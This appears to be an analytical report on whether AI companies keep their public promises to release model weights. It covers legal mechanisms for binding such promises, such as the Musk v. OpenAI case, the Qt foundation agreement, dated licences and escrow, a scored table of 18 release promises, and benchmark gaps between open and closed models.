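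But this motive depends on people running open models on Nvidia's hardware. In its reports to investors, Nvidia lists as a risk that demand for its products could fall if people run open models on competitors' platforms. DeepSeek, for example, published code in December 2026 for running its models on Huawei's chips. If free models came to run mostly on other companies' hardware, Nvidia would gain less from them, and it might stop paying for them or tie its own models more closely to its own chips. The chips developers use for open models are therefore worth watching, along with what Nvidia's executives say about openness.

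Nvidia was tested on 12 November 2026, when Jensen Huang, who had led the company for more than three decades and campaigned for the letter, resigned over personal behaviour that broke its code of conduct. The board does not intend to reinstate him, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Kress is running the company until the board finds a permanent successor. The change of leadership could be what Patell and Guest call a type shift.

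So far it doesn't look like one. *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (Ekonomist, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face when it released its results on 17 November. Huang may have negotiated the deal before he left, but the company kept supporting it without him. The purchase is also a stronger signal than the letter, because Hugging Face would lose much of its value if companies stopped publishing weights. Other developers might be less pleased, since rival chipmakers would have to rely on Nvidia to distribute the models that run on their hardware, and nothing in the announcement prevents it from favouring its own.

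### What companies gain by being seen as open

Supporting open weights can also help a company with governments, even if it publishes little, most immediately by giving it influence over rules that officials have not yet written. The more than 270 signatures on the letter made it look as though the whole industry opposed restrictions, and a company that sells closed models could share the credit with developers without giving anything up.

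Early in August, the Trump administration told AI developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The administration might well have decided the same without the letter, since Sacks had championed open weights before it appeared, though the timing suggests that the letter worked.

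The decision gives companies a modest reason to publish weights, since they avoid a test that a closed model might face, though the tests were voluntary anyway. When a company promises to publish a model only if it is safe, a government test could have given outsiders some way to check its claim that the model was safe enough or too dangerous. Without one, they have to rely on the company's own evaluation, as they did with gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open. The decision is also close to the opposite of what Amodei had asked for a week or two earlier.

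The European Union's AI Act offers a more specific benefit. Article 53 exempts makers of general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to businesses that build on their models, if the weights and architecture are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

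The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That probably rules out the largest open models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users, or require separate permission for particular commercial uses. The hosting clauses in Meta's, Moonshot's and Mistral's licences probably disqualify them, but Apache 2.0, the licence of gpt-oss and Beam, meets the guidelines.

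A company therefore has to publish its model's weights on permissive terms to get the European exemption, and signing a letter or calling the model open isn't enough. The exemption only spares companies some paperwork on models below the threshold, so it is unlikely to persuade any of them to open a flagship model. But it gives them a reason to choose Apache 2.0 over their own licence for smaller models they already planned to publish.

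## Ways of making a release promise legally binding

An open letter creates no legal duty, and most of the promises described so far were social media posts or company announcements. Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding statements in court and lost. Software developers have had more success with agreements and licences that take effect without a lawsuit, and some of these could be adapted to model weights.

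### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, alleging that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement. He dropped that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the federal case grew to 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others.

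Musk's contract claim was weak from the start. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found in March 2025 that, apart from some emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists", and she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. In October she made Musk choose between two overlapping claims. He dropped the one for breach of an implied contract, an agreement that a court infers from how people behaved. He kept the one for unjust enrichment, in which he argued that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit he had given it.

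Musk's main remaining claim was breach of a charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose, the charity must use it for that purpose, but a gift for the charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Musk testified that he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a non-profit and that it would be open source. OpenAI said he had set no conditions. In January 2026 the judge held that the alleged conditions were specific enough to create a trust and that a trial had to settle whether he had set them, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). This is probably the closest a court has come to treating "open source" as an enforceable duty of an AI developer.

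OpenAI (2026) told the court in April that four claims against it were set for trial, two of them for kinds of fraud. When the jury gave its verdict on 18 May, the only claims left were for breach of trust, for unjust enrichment, and against Microsoft for helping OpenAI breach the trust. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

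Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, starting when he discovered the problem or should have. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The jury gave no reasons, but Musk had complained publicly before all three dates, writing in September 2020 that Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 seemed like "the opposite of open".

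Musk said he would appeal, and there seems to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December 2026. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on competition law, which has little to do with openness.

### What the case leaves undecided

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders bound it to anything. Even if Musk had won, OpenAI might not have had to release any weights. He wanted its leaders removed, its restructuring undone and more than $130 billion paid to its non-profit arm. He also wanted an order that OpenAI honour its commitment to open research, but he doesn't seem to have asked for the release of any particular model.

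The judge's ruling on who may sue is more useful, though narrow. Until 1964, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The judge held that a donor can too. This doesn't help a developer who built a product around an expected release, because the developer donated nothing. Most AI companies take investments and payments rather than gifts, so the trust argument applies to few of them.

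Fraud law reaches further, but it covers only some broken promises. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. Musk's best evidence was private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months after professing its commitment to the non-profit, "it was a lie". Few plaintiffs will find notes like these. A company has also not committed fraud if it meant its promise but changed its mind when the model turned out to be valuable, which is the usual problem with promises of open weights.

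The time limits also favour a company that becomes less open gradually. OpenAI published a little less each year, so a critic who sued early would have had little to complain about, while waiting for proof risked missing the deadline to sue. A promise with a date avoids this problem because it is clear when the company broke it.

The court files contain one firm commitment about openness, and it was a commitment not to open a model. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI gave it an exclusive contractual right to commercialise one model for a year, during which the model could not be open source. OpenAI promised the public only that it would "seek" to share its technology.

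### The KDE Free Qt Foundation

Qt is a toolkit for building the windows, menus and buttons of computer programs. In the late 1990s a Norwegian company, Trolltech, sold it to businesses, and volunteers used a free edition to build KDE, a desktop for Linux. The free edition's licence did not meet the usual standards for free software. Many programmers feared that Trolltech or a later owner would withdraw the free edition, and in 1997 some of them started a rival desktop, GNOME, largely for that reason.

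In 1998 Trolltech and KDE e.V., the association that represents the KDE volunteers, set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation and signed an agreement with it. If Trolltech or a later owner releases no free version of Qt for 12 months, the foundation may publish Qt under a BSD-style licence, which permits almost any use. The foundation's board has two members from the company and two from KDE, and KDE's members decide ties. The agreement remains in force after a takeover, merger or bankruptcy.

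The remedy is severe because of how Qt makes money. The free edition's terms require developers to share certain code or let users replace parts of the program, and companies that dislike this buy a commercial licence. Under a BSD-style licence, none of them would need to buy one. The company would therefore lose its main product by breaking the promise, while keeping it costs nothing. The CSET brief calls this kind of commitment tying hands. Trolltech made the promise when it badly needed KDE's developers, some of whom were ready to leave.

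Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008, Digia took over Qt by 2012, and Digia spun it off as The Qt Company in 2016. Over that time, the owners renewed and updated the agreement, and the foundation has never had to use its power.

Qt's owners have nevertheless used the delay that the agreement allows. In January 2020 The Qt Company announced that it would reserve long-term support releases, which businesses prefer for their steady supply of fixes, for paying customers. That April Olaf Schmidt-Wischhöfer, a KDE representative on the foundation's board, wrote that the company was considering limiting every release to paying customers for its first 12 months, because the pandemic had hurt its income. The company replied that this did not reflect its plans. But paying customers got the fixes in Qt 5.15.3 in March 2021, and everyone else got them a year later, exactly when the agreement required. A company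 allowed to delay a release for a year will probably do so when money is short. A year's delay is bearable for a toolkit, but a year-old language model may have little value left.

### Licences that open by themselves

The database company MariaDB devised the Business Source License in the 2010s to put the promise into the licence itself. Anyone may read, copy and change the code immediately, but may use it in production only as far as the owner allows. The owner must name a change date and a standard open licence. The open licence applies automatically on that date or four years after the version is published, whichever comes first. The owner cannot withdraw this later permission from people who already have the earlier one.

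An open licence on existing versions of its software did not stop HashiCorp from restricting later ones. Its tool Terraform, which programmers use to set up servers and networks from written descriptions, had been under the open Mozilla Public License since 2014. On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp announced that future versions of its products would come under the Business Source License, which bars companies from using them to compete with HashiCorp. The company complained that some vendors profited from its work without contributing. It could make the change because outside contributors had signed agreements letting it relicense their code.

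HashiCorp could not restrict the versions of Terraform it had already published. Companies that sold services built on Terraform used the last open code to start a separate project, or fork, called OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation adopted the project in September 2023, and its developers released their first stable version in January 2024. HashiCorp later accused them of copying newer, restricted code, which they denied. IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025, but it cannot stop the restricted versions from becoming open. The first of these dates from October 2023 and will become open in October 2027.

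Model weights would be harder to fork than Terraform's code. A few dozen engineers can maintain and improve that code, but producing the next generation of a model from its weights takes data and a great deal of computing power. When Meta closed its best models, Llama users kept the versions they had but couldn't continue the series. An AI company that closes its future models therefore has less to fear from its former users than HashiCorp had.

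### Public pledges and reliance

Companies also make promises to the world at large about patents. IBM pledged 500 patents to open-source developers in 2005. In 2014 Musk announced that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its electric car patents in good faith, and Tesla later described the pledge on its website as irrevocable and binding on its successors. Musk's companies can evidently write a promise meant to last, but xAI's licence for Grok 2 is revocable.

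Public promises to release models fit contract law poorly because the public gives nothing in return. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a US court can still enforce a promise if the promiser should have expected others to act on it, they did act on it, and it would be unjust to let the promiser break it. Normally, each person seeking enforcement must show that they knew of the promise and relied on it, which is hard for a company that simply adopted a widely used technology.

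Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, proposed a way to make public patent pledges easier to enforce in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015). FRAND commitments are promises to license patents on fair terms. Contreras borrowed from securities law, where American courts presume that investors relied on a company's public statements because the share price reflected them. He argued that courts could likewise presume that a market relied on a public pledge if its maker intended to influence that market. A company could then enforce the pledge without proving that its own engineers had read it.

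His argument is persuasive for patents but applies only partly to open weights. A patent pledge is a promise not to sue, so a court enforces it by dismissing a lawsuit. A release promise requires the company to hand something over, and American courts are more reluctant to order that than to award money. The award would probably be what a developer had spent in reliance on the promise, perhaps a few months' salaries, which is too little to deter xAI. Most promises to release weights are also too vague to support such a claim. Musk's promise about Grok 3, which included a date, is one of the few that might be definite enough, but nobody seems to have sued over it.

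### Five devices applied to weights

None of the companies compared here seems to have bound itself in any of the following ways to publish a future model.

#### A dated licence

A company could publish a model under restrictive terms that change to Apache 2.0 on a stated date. Nobody would have to sue to enforce the change, because users could start relying on the new terms that day and cite the licence if the company sued them. This approach suits the hosting clauses of Mistral, Moonshot and Meta especially well, since each could protect its income for, say, nine months and then let any company host the model. The custom licences described here don't appear to include such a date.

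A safety exception in a dated licence would be nearly useless, because the model's weights are already public. The company has to finish its safety tests before it publishes them, as it would with any open model. Its reason for refusing a dated licence would be commercial, since an older model may still earn money from customers who dislike switching. The Business Source License's four-year limit would cost an AI company almost nothing and be of little value to users. A dated licence also doesn't help with a closed model, because people can't use weights they don't have.

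#### Weights in escrow

Escrow solves that problem by giving the file to a third party. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software already pay agents to hold its source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI company could deposit a model with a foundation on the day the model goes on sale, together with a signed licence that takes effect on the promised date. If the company hadn't published the model by then, the foundation would publish it. The foundation could defend its right to do so in court as a party to the agreement, and developers could sue too if the agreement named them as beneficiaries.

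The foundation would have to check that it had received the right model, for example by running it on a few thousand prompts and comparing the answers with those of the paid service. It would also have to protect the model file from theft by criminals and foreign governments. The company could encrypt the file and divide the key among five trustees so that any three together could open it.

The safety exception is the difficult part. Suppose the company also deposits $4 million, which it forfeits if it blocks the release. In the invented example from the first section, a company earned $6 million by publishing and $8 million by breaking its word ($10 million from exclusive sales less $2 million in lost reputation). With the deposit, breaking its word earns only $4 million, so it publishes. But if it can keep both the deposit and its reputation by claiming that the model is dangerous, it will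 do so and earn $10 million. If it forfeits the deposit even when the model really is dangerous, it has a reason to publish the model anyway.

A better rule would return the deposit only if an outside assessor, chosen when the company made the promise, agreed that the model had crossed a threshold set at the same time. Suppose the assessor accepts one false claim in five. A company that lies then earns $10 million with a 20% chance and $4 million otherwise, or $5.2 million on average, so publishing still pays better. If the assessor accepts two in five, lying earns $6.4 million on average and pays better than publishing. The agreement could also make each finding expire after six months unless the assessor renewed it, so that a temporary concern would not justify withholding the model permanently.

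A company might reasonably refuse all this on security grounds, because every extra copy could be stolen. It might also doubt that anyone could write a good threshold a year ahead. OpenAI had rated no model "Critical" for cybersecurity when it released gpt-oss, but gave Astra that rating a year later. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That removes one practical obstacle to a later release, but Anthropic keeps the files itself and hasn't promised to publish them.

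#### A charter clause

A company could write the duty to publish into its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. OpenAI came closest to doing this. Its certificate, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, stated that the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

The words "seek" and "when applicable" left the decision to OpenAI. A stronger clause would specify a class of models and a maximum delay before release, and would let the company withhold a model only after independent directors published a written finding based on criteria fixed in advance. Meta's board committee could make these findings, but Meta has not added that task to the committee's charter.

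Developers still could not sue to enforce the promise. In a non-profit, that right belongs mainly to the attorney general, the directors and, on the judge's reading of California law, some donors. In an ordinary company it belongs to shareholders, who may prefer closed models and can vote to amend the charter unless the company gives an outside foundation a special share with a veto over amendments. A company could reasonably refuse to put the promise in its charter, because a charter lasts for decades and nobody knows what a model will be able to do in ten years.

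#### A customer contract

A large customer could require the company, as a term of its purchase, to publish the model's weights by a set date. If the company missed the date, the customer would receive a refund or its own copy of the weights. Only the customer could sue, but it would have a clear contract and lawyers. The contract could also let the company delay publication for safety reasons, but require it to give the customer a discount for each month it did so.

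The main obstacle is that few customers would pay for a model to be released to everyone. Most would be content with a private copy, like those Mistral sold of Medium 3, and may prefer that their competitors not have one. Governments are the most likely exception, because they could require publication as a condition of public money. Companies might also not want to owe refunds to dozens of customers over a single delay. A contract like this may exist privately, but no company has announced one.

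#### A statement in a securities filing

Investors and regulators can sue a listed company that misleads investors, even if the statement was not in a formal filing. In March 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had misled Twitter's shareholders with two posts in 2022. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge set aside the finding on one post but upheld the finding on the other, which described a deal as "temporarily on hold", and that Musk has appealed.

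SpaceX has been publicly traded since June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* (2026). Its statement in July that it planned to open the weights of its Grok models therefore carried more legal risk than Musk's earlier promises about Grok 3. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

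But securities law protects investors' money, so it would not secure developers' access to a model. Shareholders would have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it and that they lost money as a result. Twitter's shares fell 9.7% on the day of Musk's post, but if a company announced that it would keep closed a valuable model it had promised to release, its shares might well rise, and nobody with a right to sue would have a loss to claim.

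A securities filing could still make a safety exception harder to abuse. The company could list the conditions under which it would withhold a model and promise to tell investors when it invoked one. A false explanation would then itself be a misleading statement. Company lawyers have good reason to resist, since shareholders can later quote each specific sentence in a complaint. They are more likely to describe openness as a current strategy that may change.

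## How often the promises were kept

None of the companies was legally bound to publish its models. Between March 2024 and November 2026, eight of them made 18 promises specific enough to check. They kept 11, kept one late, partly kept two, and let three lapse. One is still pending. About a third of these judgments are debatable.

### Which statements count

A statement counts as a promise here if a company or its head publicly said the company would release the weights of a named model or a clearly defined class of models. "We plan to" counts the same as "we will" because developers act on both. If a company named several models in one post, each model counts as a separate promise.

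Repeating a promise, as Musk did when he replied "Yes" about Grok 3 in February 2026, doesn't count as making a new one. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported the reply as confirmation that the release would come "soon", a word Musk had not used. LatestLY rated its own story 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness because it had checked Musk's account, but the check confirmed only that he had written the reply.

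The rule excludes promises about code, general declarations such as Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, and Meta's preview of Behemoth, which implied a release without announcing one. It also excludes Musk's general policy on older Grok models, because his promises about Grok 2 and Grok 3 already cover the cases where that policy clearly applied.

Mistral's May 2025 hint about a large model is the hardest case to classify. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), Mistral put "open" in quotation marks and didn't mention weights, so the hint is not counted as a promise. If it were, it would be a promise kept late, because the model arrived 209 days later (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025).

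### The 18 promises

A dagger marks a doubtful outcome. Running totals go up to 5 December 2026. Here, "early 2026" ends on 31 March and "about 6 months" means exactly six months.

| Promised | Company and model | Wording on timing | Outcome | Days from promise to release | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | xAI, Grok-1 | "This week" | Kept | 6 | 0 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek, open models after R1-Lite | Soon | Kept† | About 60 | No date set |
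| February 2025 | xAI, Grok 2 | Once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months | Kept in part† | About 185 | No date set |
| 24 February 2025 | Alibaba, QwQ-Max | "Soon" | Lapsed | None after 649 | No date set |
| 24 February 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max | "Soon" | Lapsed | None after 649 | No date set |
| 24 February 2025 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B | None | Kept | About 10 | No date set |
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI, an open-weight reasoning model | "In the coming months" | Kept† | 127 | No date set |
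| 23 August 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | "In about 6 months" | Lapsed | None after 469 | 285 so far |
| 9 October 2025 | Reflection, its first frontier model | Early 2026 | Kept late† | 372 | 199 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta, open models in the Muse family | None | Kept | 124 | No date set |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | By 27 July | Kept | 11 | 0 |
| 27 July 2026 | xAI (as SpaceXAI), the Grok line | None | Pending | None after 131 | No date set |
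| 3 August 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | The following week | Kept in part | 9 | 0 |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | "In coming weeks" | Kept† | 66 | No date set |
| 5 October 2026 | Reflection, Beam | Later that month | Kept | 11 | 0 (15 early) |
| 6 October 2026 | Mistral, Large 4 | By the end of the month | Kept | 23 | 0 (2 early) |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 4 November | Kept | 12 | 0 |
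| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba, smaller Qwen4 models | "Soon" | Kept† | 18 | No date set |

The wording of the Grok-1 promise comes from TRT World's *Elon Musk's xAI to release ChatGPT rival Grok publicly*. Alibaba's promise of a release "soon" counts as lapsed after 649 days.

A more lenient judge would count xAI's promise to release Grok 2 as kept, because the company did publish the weights, and would also count Reflection's promise of a first model if the deadline was the end of 2026. A stricter judge would say that DeepSeek never released the model it had previewed, that OpenAI missed its June date, and that Alibaba has published only one of the smaller Qwen4 models it promised.

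Whether Meta kept its promise on Muse Spark 1.2 depends on which account of the promise one uses. Sunil's *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said on Instagram that Meta would open the model's weights, but gives no date. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* also gives no date, while Adnkronos' *Meta* says the release would come within a few weeks. Axios reported that Meta promised only "a version" of the model. If Meta promised the model itself, it kept the promise only in part, because it gave the public version extra safety training. The text of Meta's October announcement doesn't identify the public model as version 1.2, although the file name of its main illustration does.

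Of the 17 promises that have come due, the companies kept 11 by the verdicts above, 13 on the generous reading and 7 on the harsh one.

All of these verdicts count a promise as kept if the company released open weights, even when it had said "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. By that standard, companies have probably never fully kept a promise to open-source a large model.

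### Does the wording matter?

| Wording or circumstance | Promises | Kept | Kept late | Kept in part | Lapsed | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named model | 12 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| General class | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Calendar deadline | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No deadline, or a vague one | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Company already had the model working | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
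| Model unfinished or not yet chosen | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explicit condition | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No explicit condition | 16 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three lapsed promises named a specific model. No promise about a class of models has lapsed, probably because the company can choose which member of the class to publish. For example, DeepSeek could release R1 instead of R1-Lite, and Meta could satisfy Zuckerberg's promise about the Muse family with a model small enough to run on one graphics card. This flexibility also means that promises about a class tell developers less about what they will get.

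Setting a date seems to make little difference to whether companies keep their promises. They kept five of the eight promises with a calendar deadline and six of the nine others that have fallen due. But promises without a calendar deadline are harder to judge, and four of the six counted as kept are doubtful, compared with none of the five. If a company says only "soon", a judge has to decide how long that is, and tends to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

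The time until the deadline matters more. Companies published weights on time for all six promises with a deadline less than a month away, although Alibaba's weights lacked some of the features of Qwen3.8-Max. Companies missed the other two deadlines, for Grok 3 and Reflection's first model, which were several months away.

Companies kept their promises no more often when the model already worked. Alibaba was already selling Qwen2.5-Max when it promised to release the weights, and Grok 3 had been on sale for six months when Musk promised its weights.

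Only two promises came with an explicit condition. OpenAI's depended on safety, and Musk's promise to release Grok 2 depended on the next model being stable. Both companies released a model, so no company has yet used an explicit condition to withhold a promised model for good. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a company that wants a way out can avoid making a promise specific enough to count. Zuckerberg attached his 2024 safety condition to a general policy that named no model.

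### October 2026 and the open-ended promises

In October 2026, Reflection, Mistral and Moonshot each promised to release a named model by a date less than four weeks away. They released the models 11, 23 and 12 days later, respectively. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed Moonshot's release. Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) had confirmed in July that Moonshot also released K3 on time.

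The promises without a date took much longer. Five of the ten had produced no weights after 125 days, and three of those five still haven't. Mozilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and its own calculation gives 4.4 months. By the time a company keeps an undated promise to release a leading closed model, someone else has probably published an open model about as good.

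The October promises were more reliable but gave developers at most 23 days' notice. That is long enough to reserve computers and test a preview, but it doesn't help a start-up decide which company's models to build on for the next two years.

### Why 11 out of 17 is not a probability

The companies kept 11 of the 17 promises that have fallen due (65%), but that rate is not a reliable guide to whether they will keep the next one. Even if every promise were independent and had the same chance of being kept, 17 cases would be too few to estimate that chance precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 83%.

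The promises aren't independent, either. Musk or his company made four of the 18, and Alibaba made five, three of them in a single post. Those two companies made all three of the promises that lapsed. The other six companies made nine promises, kept eight and were late with one. Two of the nine were Reflection's, and a single release, Beam, fulfilled both. Averaging the share kept by each of the eight companies gives 78%, which is no more correct than 65% but shows how much the answer depends on the method.

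A list drawn largely from news coverage may contain too many famous failures. Reddit users still complain about Grok 3, but hardly anyone recalls that Alibaba delivered QwQ-32B in about ten days. The list may also miss obscure failures, because when a little-known company promises weights and then drops the subject, news outlets rarely report it.

Companies also choose what to promise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finishes 20 models, decides to publish eight, and announces six of those two weeks ahead. It will probably keep all six promises while publishing only 40% of its models. It has a perfect record because it announces releases only after deciding on them, and a developer can't learn anything about the other 14 models from that record. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed doesn't count against it here, because it never promised to open that model.

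### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues faced similar difficulties when they scored companies on their White House commitments. They took all 30 indicators word for word from the commitments and counted only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before the team settled the rest. The team calls this substantial agreement, but two people guessing would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions with about as many yeses as noes. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, which is also the reason for most of the daggers in the table of release promises.

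Companies scored worst on protecting weights from theft, at 17% on average. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two out of three, the highest mark, so Google and Amazon, the only others above zero, must have scored one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, which matches the 17% average in the paper's abstract but not the 22.9% in its body.

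The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. Meta, one of the 11 companies that scored zero, was releasing the weights of its best language models at the time, so it had less to protect than most.

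High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, or marking AI-made sound and images so people can recognise them, but many got full marks only because they made no models that generate either.

So it makes little sense to compare the 53% with the 65% for open weights, which outsiders can check directly.

### Trackers

AI Lab Watch keeps a page of AI companies' safety commitments, separate from the scorecard it uses to grade the companies. Mozilla's report is closer to what developers need. One of the three categories in its ranking of the ten best models on 1 September 2026 is "Weights promised, not shipped". Meta's promise about Muse Spark 1.2 was 22 days old on that date and would have belonged in that category.

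A ranking covers a single moment, and a model can leave it because the company published the weights or because better models pushed it out of the top ten. Nobody seems to track release promises from announcement to outcome. When Alibaba replaced QwQ-Max with Qwen3 in April 2025, its promise to open Qwen2.5-Max stopped getting attention.

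## Which observable signs separate investment from publicity

Whether a company kept its past promises is weak evidence of whether it will keep the next one, partly because companies choose what to promise. Developers can also look at what the company is doing when it makes the promise. This conduct is good evidence if outsiders can see it before the release is due and it is a costly signal in Spence's sense, meaning one that is harder to send for a company that doesn't intend to keep its promise. None of the signs below would have predicted every outcome correctly.

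### The gap between a company's best closed and best open models

A company that publishes weights mainly for attention can give away a weak model and keep the strong one. Outsiders can check this by comparing the two on the same test. Many use the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, programming, science and general knowledge.

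The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models in November 2026, which also shows how many services offer each model.

| Open model | Score | Points behind the best open model | Does its maker sell a stronger model? | Hosting services listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 46 | 0 | No | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 13 | Apparently not | About 25 |
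| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 20 | No | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 20 | 26 | Yes, Qwen4-Max | 10 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 18 | 28 | No | 5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 14 | 32 | No | 9 |

The list leaves out Alibaba's larger open model and Muse Spark Open, which reportedly scored 25 in late October. At that time, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly scored 58 and the best open models 32, a gap of 26 points. Moonshot cut that gap to 12 points on 4 November by publishing K3.1 Pro. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had already replaced Opus 5.5 as the best closed model on 28 October, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better in November. The gap between the best open and closed models is therefore more than 12 points.

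Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)* lists GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, at 45 points on an earlier version. Version 5 gives it 32. Lambert reported a score of 38 for the preview of Mistral Large 4 in mid-October. The finished model scores 26, even though Mistral had trained it for three more weeks.

Comparing gaps across versions can badly mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at six points in April, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and the best open models at 54. October's gap of 26 points is more than four times as large, but it was measured on version 5, which dropped four of the old tests, added harder ones and relies mostly on private data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by 8 to 10 months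 on private tests and only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some models have probably seen the public questions during training.

A small gap between a company's best model and its best open model can mislead, because a company whose best model is weak gives up little by publishing it. Reflection's gap is zero because it sells nothing better than Beam, but Beam is 28 points behind K3.1 Pro. Meta's gap is large. Lambert ranks its closed Muse Wonder just behind Opus 5.5. Assuming, as a guess, that Wonder would score 50 on version 5, it would be 25 points ahead of Muse Spark Open.

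A company can make the gap between its open and hosted models look smaller by delaying the launch of a stronger hosted model until it has published the weaker open one. It can also advertise the hosted model's scores on the download page, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.8-Max, so outsiders should test the downloaded files themselves.

A wide gap between a company's best open and closed models would have been a correct warning about Qwen2.5-Max in February 2025, because Alibaba had kept its Max models closed. It would also have been correct about Grok 3, since xAI's best open model was two generations behind Grok 4 when Musk made his promise. It would have been wrong about OpenAI in March 2025, when the company's newest open general-purpose language model was GPT-2, and about Meta in August 2026. Both companies were changing their policy, which a gap measured beforehand can't show.

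### Release lag

Differences in time are easier to interpret than index points. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts the months between an open model and the earliest closed model that reached its score. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. Only 23 of the 324 open models in the data beat every open model before them, so most open releases give developers nothing better than they could already download.

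Epoch AI's latest overall estimate is an average lag of four months, covering January to May 2026. That corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyberattack and defence as of October 2026, and at about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

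These figures give a rough standard for a single company's release lag. If a company near the frontier publishes a model's weights within four months, those weights may well be the best available. xAI took a year to publish Grok 2. Meta took 71 days to publish Muse Spark Open, but that model still trailed the leading Chinese models because Muse Spark 1.2 had not been at the frontier.

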